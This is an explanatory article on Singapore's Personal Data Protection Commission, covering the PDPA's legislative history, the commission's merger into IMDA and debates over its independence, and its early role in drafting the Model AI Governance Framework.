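# Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission: its history, its place within IMDA and its early role in AI governance

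## How Singapore came to have a data protection commission

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), the law on how private organisations collect, use, disclose and protect personal data. It began work on 2 January 2013. In its first years it was a small group of appointed members that relied on the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), which regulated telecommunications and promoted the technology industry, for its administration. IDA was a statutory board, the Singaporean term for a public body that has its own Act of Parliament and staff and answers to a minister. Since October 2016 the commission has been legally the same body as IDA's successor, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

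The ministry responsible for the commission was called the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Arts (MICA) while officials drafted the PDPA. It became the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) late in 2012 and has been the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) since 2024.

### Twenty-two years of proposals

A general data protection law had been proposed long before Parliament took it up. Chen Show Mao, an opposition MP who spoke on the bill in 2012, reminded the House that the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, a body for the legal profession, had made "a case for legislation" in a 1990 working paper. *Data privacy risk overlooked in IT rush*, a critical article from May 2000, describes what is probably the same episode. About ten years earlier, a committee had recommended a computer misuse law and a data privacy law, but Parliament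 passed only the first. The critic's explanation, a guess at motive that fits what followed, was that a computer misuse law mainly protected big organisations, whereas a privacy law would have put new duties on them and on the government, just when the government wanted everybody to computerise.

A series of voluntary codes followed, whose history Lehdonvirta (2004) set out in *European Union Data Protection Directive*. The National Internet Advisory Committee, an official panel of experts, wrote the first in 1998 for online commerce, and about a hundred businesses subscribed to the accreditation scheme that adopted it. But the committee had not written it with European law in mind. The European Union's 1995 directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without an "adequate" level of protection, and the EU was Singapore's third largest trading partner. So the committee started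 again. Its draft of February 2002 covered every sector and borrowed from a Canadian standard, which was based on guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had issued in 1980. IDA and the National Trust Council, a joint venture of government and industry, held a public consultation on the draft and published the result that December as the Model Data Protection Code.

Companies could voluntarily sign up to the code and display a mark to win customers' confidence. Lehdonvirta tested it against the criteria that European regulators used and found gaps even for companies that had signed up. The code covered only electronic data, not paper files, and it excluded anything an employer held about its staff. Other privacy provisions were scattered across older statutes. An IDA director had told an audience in Hong Kong that Singapore had more than 150 laws with such provisions.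 Lehdonvirta replied that the count (161 on the committee's own list) included secrecy clauses of every sort, including ones that protected government secrets or company accounts.

Legislation became a serious prospect in October 2005, when a subcommittee from several ministries began to review the question, according to *After Privacy* (Chesterman, 2012). More than five years later, in February 2011, then minister Lui Tuck Yew announced that the government would introduce a data protection law.

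MICA then held three public consultations, whose dates are listed in IMDA's *Public Consultation by MICA on Proposed Personal Data Protection Bill for Singapore* (2012). The first, in September and October 2011, drew comments from 49 organisations and 11 individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Singapore's Revised Proposal For A Personal Data Protection Law* (2012). It also produced demand for a national register of people who did not want telemarketing calls. IAPP's *Singapore released proposed personal data protection bill* (2012) links the second consultation, on this Do Not Call registry, directly to that public interest. For the third, from 19 March to 30 April 2012, the ministry published the whole draft bill, which Chesterman calls unusual.

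MICA first planned to give companies that only process data for a client the same duties as the client. After most respondents objected, it created a separate category, the "data intermediary", with far lighter duties. The bill went to Parliament in September 2012 and passed on 15 October.

### The government's reasons

Yaacob Ibrahim, the minister who took the bill through Parliament, gave consumer protection and commercial benefits as reasons for it in his second reading speech, which opened the main debate. According to Out-Law (2012), a law firm's news service, he said that nothing at the time stopped organisations from collecting, sharing or selling people's data without their consent. *Reed, Michael v Bellingham, Alex* (2022), a Singapore Court of Appeal judgment, reproduces passages in which he told MPs that the law would "strengthen our position as a trusted business hub", put Singapore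 level with other countries that had such laws, and make it easier to move data across borders. He also wanted to keep compliance costs manageable.

Which of these counted for more is disputed. Chesterman, a law professor who joined the PDPC's advisory committee soon afterwards, thought the primary motive was economic. He argued that most data protection laws aim to slow the flow of data, whereas Singapore passed this one to increase it. He noted that the Act never uses the word "privacy", and that its purpose clause balances the right of individuals to protect their data against the "need" of organisations to use it. Ten years later, when deciding whether a person could sue under the Act for emotional distress, the Court of Appeal read the same speech differently. It accepted that Parliament had economic interests in mind, but refused to infer that Parliament had wanted weak protection for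 individuals, and pointed to the minister's promise of "much needed protection".

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Chesterman was explaining why the government acted when it did, after two decades of not acting. The record mostly supports him, as the announcement of February 2011 already referred to Singapore as a trusted hub for data management and processing. The court was deciding what rights the Act confers, and the reasons for the Act's timing matter much less to that question.

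### The first commission

Section 5 of the PDPA provides for the commission. In the current text the commission is "the person designated" under that section, wording that suits the arrangement since 2016, in which IMDA holds the role. The body that started in January 2013 was a group of individual members with a three-year term. The fullest account of it is the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Commission and Advisory Committee to Administer and Advise on Personal Data Protection* (2012), a press release of 20 December 2012. The ministry announced there that IDA would "support" the commission, and it listed the members with their posts:

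| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Leong Keng Thai (chairman) | Deputy Chief Executive and Director-General of Telecoms and Post, IDA |
| Aileen Chia | Deputy Director-General of Telecoms and Post, IDA |
| James Kang Eng Guan | Assistant Chief Executive, Government Chief Information Office, IDA |
| Koh Li-Na | Deputy Director and Covering Director for Infocomm Policy, IDA |
| Ong Tong San | Director of Competition and Market Access, IDA |
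| Amos Tan Wei Ngee | Director for Government ICT Strategy and Performance Management, and Director for Data Protection, IDA |

All six were serving IDA officers. Three came from telecoms regulation, and a fourth, Koh, ran the division that made telecoms and data protection policy. Kang and Tan worked on the government's computer systems. At the official launch in May 2013, Leong described IDA as the commission's administrative body and thanked it for helping to create the commission (*Speech by Mr Leong Keng Thai Chairman of PDPC*, 2013). So the new regulator was formally separate from IDA, but the people who ran it kept their IDA jobs.

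The Data Protection Advisory Committee, a separate body whose members came from outside IDA, could advise the commission but not direct it. It had eight members with two-year terms and was chaired by Liew Woon Yin, a former head of the intellectual property office. The other members were Chesterman, a policy researcher, a technology investor, the heads of the main business federation and the consumers' association, the chief executive of the agency for small businesses, and the Second Solicitor-General. The committee evidently discussed real cases as well as policy. Lam Chee Kin, a bank lawyer who joined later, wrote in the PDPC's *Annual Report 2015/16* of debates on "policy positions and enforcement decisions".

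The commission's functions were to promote awareness of data protection and to administer and enforce the Act. It provided training and publicity, issued advisory guidelines on how it interpreted the law, ran the Do Not Call registry, and worked with industry regulators such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore. It could investigate on a complaint or on its own initiative, or decline to investigate. It could also order an organisation to stop using data or to destroy it, and impose a penalty of up to S$1 million. It could not award compensation, but the Act gave individuals a separate right to sue for it.

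The Act came into force in stages to give businesses time to prepare. The provisions that set up the commission took effect on 2 January 2013. Most of the provisions on the Do Not Call registry followed on 2 December 2013 and 2 January 2014, and the data protection duties, the core of the Act, took effect on 2 July 2014. The commission therefore had no data protection duties to enforce for its first eighteen months, and it spent much of that time explaining the law and holding consultations. By May 2013 officials had briefed nearly 1,000 organisations, and Leong was promising businesses a "balanced and pragmatic approach".

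### The exclusion of public agencies

From the start, the government intended the law only for the private sector. Section 4 of the current *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (2012), published on Singapore Statutes Online, exempts any "public agency" from the data protection duties. The term covers ministries, other organs of state, tribunals, and statutory boards that the minister names in the government gazette. When the bill passed, the exemption also covered private organisations acting on an agency's behalf.

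Chen argued against this in the October 2012 debate, taking the government's reasons one at a time. Ministers had argued that agencies already followed their own rules, which gave similar protection and were stricter in places. Chen answered that rules in statutes such as the Official Secrets Act would survive anyway, because the PDPA gives way to other written law. The public could not know what the other rules were, and Parliament had no say when officials changed them. A common minimum also would not stop any agency from being stricter. Ministers had also argued that agencies need to share information, above all in emergencies. Chen replied that existing statutes already allowed much of that sharing, and that the bill had broad exceptions for emergencies and the national interest.

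He argued that because agencies use personal data to decide matters such as who receives a wage supplement, citizens need to see and correct government files at least as much as a shop's. Citizens could also take a grievance against a company to the new commission, but it was unclear where they could take one against a ministry.

The complaint about unpublished rules was widespread. Bloomberg Law's analyst made it in April 2012, and Chesterman wrote that the claim of "similar levels of protection" was hard to evaluate because the rules were unpublished. Huang (2012), in *S'pore data protection law should include govt*, recalled a man who came home in 2002 after years abroad and was contacted by the state matchmaking agency. The agency had got his details from the Ministry of Defence, which held his national service records. An IDA spokesperson replied that the government had since tightened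 its policies and that the ministry no longer shared such details. The spokesperson defended excluding the government from the law, saying that agencies must be able to share data in the public interest "without impediment". Some lawyers were less critical than Chen. One told Huang that replacing an existing regime might cause confusion, and another pointed out that Malaysia also exempted its government.

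The question came up again in February 2019, when the MP Sylvia Lim asked whether breaches in the public sector called for an end to public agencies' exemption from the PDPA. The Ministry of Communications and Information said no in *MCI's response to PQ on public agencies' exemption from PDPA* (2019). It cited internal instruction manuals that had governed agencies' handling of personal data since 2001, regular audits, and the Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018, which made it a crime for public servants to misuse data. It also argued that each company is individually accountable for the data it holds, whereas the government treats data as a common resource, so that an officer at a social service office can check an applicant's eligibility from other agencies' records without asking for the documents again.

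The 2018 Act answered only part of Chen's objection, by putting some of the rules in a published statute with criminal penalties. The example of the social service office shows why agencies want to share data, which Chen had not disputed, but it does little to explain why a citizen should lack the rights of access and correction that a customer has. Because the exclusion means that data protection duties do not bind ministries, the PDPC also cannot order a ministry to comply with them.

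Later change has moved towards more data sharing. In January 2026, Lau put forward a bill that would let public agencies share data with outside partners, such as charities, without each person's consent (*Opening Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau, For Second Reading Of Public Sector*, 2026). A minister or a delegate would have to authorise each arrangement for a purpose the Act allows, and the partner would have to accept contractual terms on security. The PDPA has only a minor role in this. It already contains offences for individuals who misuse personal data, including data that public agencies hold, and the bill would extend them to people who work for the partners.

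### The first decisions

Enforcement against private organisations began slowly. The data protection duties took effect in July 2014, but the PDPC did not publish its first batch of decisions until April 2016, together with guidelines on how it intended to enforce the Act. The outcomes ranged from a warning to directions that included a financial penalty. From then on, the PDPC published its decision in every case where it found a breach, partly so that other organisations could learn how it interpreted the law.

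According to the annual report, the commission had found key lapses at 18 organisations by the end of September 2016. Some had secured their data so poorly that the details of thousands of people leaked or went missing; others had collected, used or disclosed data without consent. Eighteen is a small number for a law that covers nearly every business in the country, but without a count of complaints it is hard to tell whether most organisations complied or the commission enforced the law lightly. In a 2015 survey, nearly 80 per cent of organisations knew of their obligations. In his message for the report, the chairman presented the cases as encouragement to use data responsibly. He wanted organisations to move from a "compliance mindset" to accountability, meaning that they should be able to show they manage data well. By the time the report came out, IDA no longer existed and the commission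 was part of IMDA.

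## How the commission became part of IMDA, who has led it and how independent it is

In January 2016 Yaacob Ibrahim, the minister who had taken the data protection bill through Parliament, announced that two new statutory boards would replace IDA and the Media Development Authority (MDA), which regulated broadcasting, films and publishing. One was IMDA, which the PDPC would join. The other, the Government Technology Organisation, which became the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), would build and run computer systems for the state. An article by the law firm Drew & Napier (Conventus Law, 2016) dates the announcement to 15 January, and Malay Mail (2016) dates it to 21 January. The president addressed Parliament on 15 January, and the ministry's plans were an addendum to that address.

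### The reasons for the merger

Yaacob mainly argued that telecommunications and media were converging, so the old line between a phone network and a broadcaster no longer made sense. In another speech on 26 January, he pointed to Uber, a taxi company without cars, and Airbnb, a lodging company without hotel rooms, as signs of how fast technology was upsetting established businesses. A single authority could write competition and consumer rules for both industries, and would also carry out Infocomm Media 2025, the government's plan for developing them.

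None of this explains why the new body included a data protection regulator, since the PDPA covers clinics, shops and tuition centres as much as phone companies. The only reason the minister gave was "better policy synergy", according to Conventus Law's summary. In the PDPC's annual report for 2015/16, the commission's chairman added that data protection rules and the government's data policies would be "in sync" inside IMDA, and that the commission would still regulate every sector. In *Singapore restructures media, telecommunications and personal data regulators; digital business to benefit*, Koh and Tan (2016) considered the effect on companies, which would deal with one authority instead of several.

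The commission probably also joined IMDA for a practical reason, since it had always drawn its members and administration from IDA, which was about to be dissolved. GovTech would have been an odd choice because it serves the public agencies that the PDPA exempts. The real alternative was a free-standing statutory board with its own staff and budget, which officials did not discuss in their explanations.

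### What changed in law

IDA and MDA reorganised their staff from April 2016, and the legal change followed on 1 October, when most of the *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2016) took effect. Until then, section 5 of the PDPA had established the commission as a separate body. The new section 5, in the September 2020 text on Singapore Statutes Online, designates IMDA as the commission, so the PDPC is no longer a separate legal person. "PDPC" is the name under which IMDA administers the PDPA, and formal instruments sometimes omit it. For example, *Info-Communications Media Development Authority adopted Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) attributes the February 2026 regulations on sending personal data abroad to IMDA.

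All of the old commission's assets, liabilities and records passed to IMDA, according to Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*, a commentary that quotes the Act at length. The staff clauses it quotes mention only employees of MDA and of the part of IDA that was joining IMDA, and do not treat the PDPC as an employer. PDPC officials therefore presumably moved across as IDA employees, on terms the Act required to be no less favourable than before.

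The change did not free companies from existing investigations. Section 67 of the PDPA, which Proteus Cyber reproduces, kept the former commission's decisions, directions and guidelines in force, let IMDA finish whatever the commission had started, and turned pending appeals into appeals against IMDA. It also treats documents that the old chairman had signed as though IMDA's chief executive, rather than the new Commissioner, had signed them.

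### One case, from breach to appeal

The *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2020) introduced a duty to notify the commission of certain data breaches, which has applied since February 2021. For example, a retailer that discovers a hacker has copied its customer records must assess whether the breach is likely to cause significant harm to anyone or is large in scale. If either is true, the retailer must notify the commission within three calendar days of reaching that conclusion.

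The notice legally goes to IMDA, but IMDA's board does not normally decide the case. Section 8 of the PDPA allows IMDA to appoint a Commissioner, along with deputies, assistants and inspectors, from among public officers and its own employees. IMDA can then delegate its powers under the PDPA to the Commissioner. While the delegation lasts, the Commissioner must use those powers in his or her own name, and IMDA must not use them. IMDA must also publish a notice of the delegation in the government gazette.

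Under the PDPA, IMDA cannot use a power it has delegated to the Commissioner, so its board would have to end the delegation before it could take part in deciding a difficult case. This is stricter than the usual rule for Singaporean statutory boards. Parliament of Singapore's *Public Sector (Governance) Bill* (2017) made it standard that a board can still perform a function it has delegated. However, IMDA chooses the Commissioner, and section 8 does not give the Commissioner a fixed term.

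If the Commissioner finds that the retailer broke the law, he or she can impose a financial penalty only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The Commissioner must first give the retailer written notice of the proposed action and the reasons for it, with at least 14 days to respond to a proposed penalty. In setting the amount, the Commissioner must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, any profit from it, the retailer's record, and whether the penalty would prevent the business from carrying on. The maximum penalty was S$1 million until October 2022, when it rose for larger organisations to 10 per cent of their annual turnover in Singapore. The commission can also accept a voluntary undertaking from the retailer to put things right.

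Under the Act as it stood in September 2020, a retailer that disagreed with a decision could ask the commission to reconsider it once, or appeal to the Data Protection Appeal Panel, whose chairman nominates a committee of at least three members to hear the case. Each route had a 28-day limit. Either step suspended a financial penalty, but other orders stayed in force unless the commission or the committee decided otherwise. The committee could cancel or change the decision, send it back, or substitute any decision the commission could have made. The 2020 amendments renumbered these provisions, and section 48P now provides for the panel.

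The committee's decisions could be appealed to the High Court, but only on a point of law or the amount of a penalty, so the committee had the final say on disputes about the facts. The minister appoints every member of the panel from which the committee is drawn. The panel is separate from IMDA, which is an important safeguard, but it is not separate from the ministry in the way that a court is.

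### What the minister can direct

IMDA answers to the minister responsible for developing the digital economy. Legal Wires notes that the minister appoints all of IMDA's members. The minister must also approve the choice of chief executive, with the agreement of the Public Service Commission, which oversees senior public appointments. The minister also appoints the PDPC's advisory committees and must approve any regulations the PDPC makes under the PDPA.

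Beyond appointments, the minister can give IMDA directions on how it performs its functions, under section 5 of the Public Sector (Governance) Act, which came into force on 1 April 2018. Administering the PDPA is one of those functions. Clause 11 of the bill set the limits:

- A direction cannot contradict the PDPA or any other written law.
- It does not bind an agency where it would impede a function that the law requires the agency to perform independently, or a quasi-judicial function in a particular matter.
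- A minister cannot use it to demand a particular act or result in respect of a particular person.

Ong (2018), the minister in charge of the bill, explained these limits to Parliament in *Reply on Public Sector (Governance) Bill*. He said a quasi-judicial function is one that the law expects an agency to carry out on the facts of the case. His examples did not include data protection, although he mentioned IMDA's power to grant and revoke licences as an independent function. A PDPC decision to fine a company seems to fit his description of a quasi-judicial function, and the rule about particular persons would protect it anyway. A minister could lawfully tell IMDA to give more weight to innovation in its data protection work, but not to excuse a named bank from a penalty.

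The weak point is enforcement of the limits. In *Public Sector Governance Bill*, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim, who a year later questioned the exemption of public agencies, asked who would settle a dispute over whether a direction undermined an agency's independence, and to whom the agency should complain. Ong answered that officials under pressure could go to their permanent secretary or the head of the civil service and, if warranted, to the Public Service Commission or the anti-corruption bureau. He added that he had never come across such an impasse. All of those channels are inside the state, and a complaint through them need not become public.

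### The people in charge

Leong Keng Thai chaired the commission throughout its life as a separate body. Since the merger, a Commissioner has led it.

| Name | Office | Start | Other post held at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong Keng Thai | Chairman | January 2013 | Deputy Chief Executive, IDA |
| Tan Kiat How | Commissioner | January 2017 | Chief Executive, IMDA |
| Lew Chuen Hong | Commissioner | 20 June 2020 | Chief Executive, IMDA |
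| Denise Wong | Commissioner | 1 April 2026 | Assistant Chief Executive, Data Innovation and Protection Group, IMDA |

According to PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020), Tan oversaw the move from compliance to accountability. He also oversaw the Model AI Governance Framework. Lew had been chief of the navy and then a deputy chief executive of IMDA. Because both men also ran IMDA, a deputy did much of the commission's daily work. Yeong Zee Kin, who had sat on the last commission before the merger, was the first deputy commissioner and signed many of the published decisions. Wong became deputy commissioner on 1 July 2023 and was promoted from that post.

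The list may be incomplete. Lee (2026), in the Business Times article *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*, calls Wong the fifth commissioner, but the table has only four names, including Leong, who held the title of chairman. If the count includes Leong, one person is missing. If it starts with the post of Commissioner, two are. Someone missing from the table could have served between October 2016, when the post was created, and Tan's arrival in January 2017, a period for which it remains unsettled who was in charge. Someone could also have served between Lew and Wong, because PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026) does not name the person Wong succeeded.

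Wong's appointment has implications for the office's independence. Tan and Lew had no superior within IMDA's management, but they were also responsible for its work promoting industry. Wong has a narrower job, but her post is one level below the chief executive. Her group also develops the data and AI industries, so one person is still responsible for both regulation and promotion.

Tan's later career shows how close the office is to government. He stepped down in June 2020 and won a seat in Parliament for the governing party the following month. By May 2026 he was a senior minister of state in the ministry that oversees IMDA, and he introduced a bill to amend IMDA's Act (Tan, 2026, *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading*). Leon Perera, another opposition MP, had raised the general problem in the January 2018 debate. He suspected that civil servants with political ambitions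 might try to please ministers, and wanted a waiting period before they could enter politics. Ong rejected the idea, arguing that officials and ministers do not have the regulatory relationship that a financial regulator and a bank have. There is no sign that Tan's plans affected any PDPC decision, but a waiting period is meant to prevent suspicion of influence as well as influence itself, and Ong's answer did not address suspicion.

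### The case for a separate regulator

The objection to the present arrangement starts from IMDA's role in promoting industry. The list of functions that Legal Wires quotes from IMDA's Act begins with promoting the competitiveness and development of the information, communications and media industry. MDDI, the ministry, also calls IMDA the "single regulator and developer" of telecommunications and media in its *Public Consultation on the Draft Info-Communications Media Development Authority (Amendment) Bill* (2025). An agency that wants technology companies to invest in Singapore has a reason to go easy on them when they mishandle data. Even without corruption, it could interpret an exception generously or employ too few investigators.

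This was not much of an issue when Parliament debated the merger, to judge by one opposition speech. An MP from the Workers' Party (2016) said that because IMDA would both regulate and promote, its board needed more people from the industry. That would make matters worse for anyone worried that a regulator is too close to business. The MP wanted practitioners from publishing, film and online news to have a voice in regulatory decisions, asked for a light touch, and supported the bill, but did not mention data protection.

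In reply, the government cites coordination and accountability to Parliament. Ong argued that a minister has to answer to Parliament for a statutory board's performance and therefore needs some power over it. A fully independent commission would be harder for MPs to question through a minister. The PDPA's purpose clause also supports the government's position, because a commission that gives weight to organisations' needs is doing what Parliament asked, whether or not it is part of IMDA.

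I would divide the question differently.

Individual decisions are protected because IMDA cannot use a power it has delegated and ministerial directions are limited. General policy has almost no such protection. IMDA, which also has an industry to promote, can influence the commission's guidelines, priorities and staffing. These matter more than any single fine because most organisations never face an investigation. The critics' best argument therefore concerns general policy, but so does the government's, which is that the arrangement improves coordination. A separate regulator would be more independent of IMDA in setting policy but would lose some of that coordination.

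### The SingHealth decision and the evidence since

The commission's best-known case tested its independence from the state more than from industry. In mid-2018 hackers stole the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics, and the medication records of some 160,000 of them, including the prime minister. SingHealth and its technology provider, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), belonged to the public health system but were companies, so the PDPA applied to them. In January 2019 the PDPC fined IHiS S$750,000 for inadequate security and SingHealth S$250,000, partly for relying too heavily on IHiS when signs of the attack appeared. These were the largest penalties the PDPC had imposed until then.

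Those fines are good evidence that the commission would punish state-owned bodies. They are weaker evidence that it could establish the facts alone, because the government had already appointed a committee of inquiry into the attack, and the PDPC drew on the committee's findings. In Parliament on 4 March 2019, Sylvia Lim asked how many staff the PDPC had, whether it could investigate another major breach by itself if the government did not call an inquiry, and whether it had ever helped a victim obtain a settlement (Lim and Goh, 2019, *Ministry of Communications and Information Committee of Supply 2019*).

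Lim's question about staffing matters to the commission's independence because a regulator that needs a government inquiry to handle its largest cases depends on the government's willingness to hold one, whatever the law provides about directions. According to her speech, the commission received between 2,200 and 3,300 enquiries and complaints a year over the previous four years. The 18 organisations with key lapses by September 2016 are few by comparison, but this is weak evidence of light enforcement because the total mixes simple questions with complaints, and complaints about telemarketing with complaints about leaked data, which is why Lim asked for a breakdown. A fairer test would compare penalties for similar breaches in the industries that IMDA promotes and in those it does not.

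The PDPC is now a member of the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, and it credits Wong with a key part in its admission. The assembly expects members to have "appropriate" autonomy and independence. By admitting the PDPC, its members accepted that the arrangement within IMDA met this standard, but the standard allows for very different institutions and does not require a regulator to be separate from an agency that promotes industry.

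A run of data breaches in November 2026 put new pressure on the commission. In a statement on 13 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Recent cyber incidents a result of opportunistic attacks exploiting common vulnerabilities* (2026), the PDPC said that early signs pointed to opportunistic attacks on common weaknesses, with no clear connection between the incidents. It told organisations to check for and patch vulnerabilities, protect passwords and other credentials, encrypt sensitive data and delete data they did not need. It also reminded them of their duty to report breaches and welcomed the growing number that were voluntarily telling customers. Any regulator, independent or not, would be expected to give such advice in the first week, so any penalties that follow will be better evidence of the commission's independence.

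## Why the data protection regulator took the lead on AI, 2017 to 2020

The PDPC began working on AI as a result of a change in how it regulated personal data. In July 2017 Yaacob Ibrahim, still the minister, made the chairman's call for accountability government policy, so that following each listed rule would no longer be enough.

### From compliance to accountability

The older approach relied heavily on consent, and Yaacob (2017), in *Speech by Dr Yaacob Ibrahim, Minister for Communications and Information*, argued that consent was becoming less effective. When the PDPA was written, people mostly supplied their data by filling in forms. By 2017, apps and home sensors were collecting it continuously, and most people accepted consent clauses without reading them. As an April Fools' joke, a British retailer had added a clause to its terms of sale under which customers surrendered their souls,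 and nearly nine in ten failed to opt out. Yaacob also admitted that the PDPC could not catch every breach, so companies had to do more to protect data themselves.

He described a company that had its customers' broad consent to disclose their bank account details while processing an insurance claim. It sent those details to a healthcare institution that needed no payment information. A check on consent alone would have found nothing wrong, because the clause permitted this, but the PDPC intervened and limited the disclosure to what was required. Under the accountability approach, such a company would need to show that it had worked out beforehand which recipient needed which data, and that someone was responsible for getting this right. The PDPC promised guides to two tools for doing this. A data protection management programme sets out a company's policies and responsibilities, and a data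 protection impact assessment identifies the risks in a particular system and how to deal with them.

The speech created no new legal duty. The guides were to come first, then a certification mark by the end of 2018, and finally amendments to the PDPA, including the duty to report data breaches. Companies that adopted accountability practices could try out the proposed rules with the PDPC before the Act changed.

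### The initiatives of 2018 to 2020

On 5 June 2018, S Iswaran, Yaacob's successor as minister, announced a discussion paper on AI, an advisory council and a research programme. Two editions of the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) followed, both launched at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

| Initiative | Date | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper on AI and personal data | 5 June 2018 | The PDPC issued it |
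| Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data | Announced 5 June 2018; first met 30 November 2018 | The minister appointed it to advise IMDA |
| Research Programme on the Governance of AI and Data Use | Announced 5 June 2018 | The National Research Foundation and IMDA paid for it; Singapore Management University ran it |
| Model Framework, first edition | 23 January 2019 | The PDPC issued it, with the council's advice |
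| Model Framework, second edition | 21 January 2020 | The PDPC issued it, with the council's advice |
| Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations | 21 January 2020 | IMDA and the PDPC produced it with a World Economic Forum centre |
| Compendium of Use Cases | 21 January 2020 | The PDPC released it |

The PDPC wrote the guidance, while the council and the research money came from the minister, IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds science for the government. IMDA is legally the PDPC, as a footnote in both editions of the Model Framework states, so the division between them was partly a matter of which name was used. In a later parliamentary answer, MCI credited the 2019 framework to IMDA without mentioning the commission.

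The PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) already contains most of what became the Model Framework. In it, the PDPC argued for "light-touch" governance that would not distort a young technology with premature rules. It thanked thirteen public-sector bodies for comments, including the health ministry, the transport regulator and an "Inter-Agency Project Team on Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence", so other parts of the government were already working on the subject.

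V.K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, chaired the council. According to ACN Newswire (2018), its members included Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, local companies that used AI, and advocates of consumer and social interests. They discussed the PDPC's paper at their first meeting. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) describes their job as helping the government develop voluntary standards and codes for companies.

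The university's law school won S$4.5 million over five years after an open competition, according to SMU (2018). Commissioner Tan Kiat How called the resulting centre independent. However, slides by his deputy, Yeong Zee Kin (ASEAN Law Association, 2019), place both funders on the programme's executive committee, along with the university and AI Singapore, the national AI programme. The slides also show a regulators' roundtable, where public agencies were to agree on common principles for AI across sectors.

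### What the Model Framework recommends

The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It is not meant for a firm whose office software happens to gain an AI feature in an update. It rests on two principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", which means that people's well-being and safety come first in their design and use. The practical advice falls into four areas:

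- **Internal governance:** deciding who is responsible for each stage of an AI system, training them, and involving senior management.
- **Human involvement:** deciding how far a person should control or supervise the system's decisions.
- **Operations:** checking data for errors and bias, documenting how the company chose its model, and testing and updating the model in use.
- **Communication:** telling customers that the company uses AI, explaining decisions, and giving people a way to question them.

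The PDPC distinguished three levels of human involvement in AI decisions. With a human in the loop, the system only makes suggestions and a person makes each decision, as when a doctor uses AI to list possible diagnoses. With a human over the loop, the system runs while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it. To choose among them, an organisation rates how likely its decision is to harm someone and how severely, then places the result on a two-by-two grid.

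In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop wants to recommend food to customers automatically, using their browsing and purchase histories. The shop first defines the harm as a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs. It rates the severity as low because customers still decide whether to buy. The probability of harm depends on how well the system works, but because the severity is so low, the shop can leave humans out of the loop whether the probability is high or low. It then reviews the assessment from time to time.

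The severity rating depends heavily on how the shop defines harm. In the 2019 edition, the PDPC added that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain people, and that the shop should consider adjusting it because of concern about diabetes. The shop's definition had left out harm to health, and if it had been included from the start, the shop might have rated the severity higher. The 2020 edition drops the sugary drinks and keeps only the advice to review. An organisation that uses the grid has to set out its reasoning, but it still decides which harms to count.

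For harder cases, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) added other factors to consider, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human control is feasible. In high-speed financial trading, for example, nobody could approve each trade. DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the grid for a system that looks for money laundering. According to Computer Weekly, it let the system decide which transactions were suspicious but kept people over the loop to intervene when necessary.

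### What came from data protection and what was new

Much of the Model Framework would have been familiar to anyone who ran a data protection programme. A company's data protection officer, who already handled its duties under the PDPA, could run the channel for customers' questions about AI and correct wrong data behind a decision. The "risk impact assessment" that the PDPC advised companies to keep and periodically review closely resembles the data protection impact assessment of 2017. As before, records of where data came from and how it changed let a company account for what it did. Telling customers about the use of AI extends the older practice of telling them how a company will use their data.

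The new parts deal with problems that remain when a company has collected and stored its data properly. A lender may hold accurate records with full consent and still be unable to say why its model refused a loan. The PDPC suggested telling the applicant what would have changed the result, for instance that the loan would have been approved if their average debt had been 15 per cent lower. It also recommended testing whether a decision would stay the same if the person belonged to a different demographic group. If a company could not explain a model, it could at least document whether the model gave consistent results in the same situation, although the PDPC warned that this was not equivalent to an explanation.

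Some of the guidance has little to do with personal data. Its examples include an airline's system for forecasting demand and scheduling flights, and a warehouse robot that must learn to avoid workers whatever the colour of their shirts. The second edition made this wider scope explicit by stating that the datasets behind AI models may include non-personal data.

### Why the PDPC and not another body

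The PDPC wrote in its 2018 paper that in a services-driven economy AI would probably run in systems that process personal data, so a framework for governing AI was also relevant to data protection. Tan (2018), in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, gave an economic reason for the PDPC's interest. He told an audience of privacy professionals that very strict data protection law might stifle innovation, but that if the data protection authority stayed silent, the public might be distrustful and slow to adopt new technology. He wanted a middle course that let businesses experiment while addressing consumers' concerns.

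These reasons explain why a data protection authority would comment on AI, but not why it wrote the general guidance for the whole private sector. The usual explanations for that are inferences.

One explanation is the breadth of the PDPC's remit, since it already dealt with companies in every industry. Yeong had told OpenGov Asia (2017) that the PDPA did not override sectoral laws and that the PDPC consulted the relevant regulator on cases in that regulator's field. The Model Framework is likewise a baseline that particular sectors can add to. But the PDPC's legal powers were narrower than its guidance. It could not, for example, give orders about an airline's scheduling model that used no personal data. Its remit therefore explains why it knew the companies it was addressing, but only partly explains its authority to address them.

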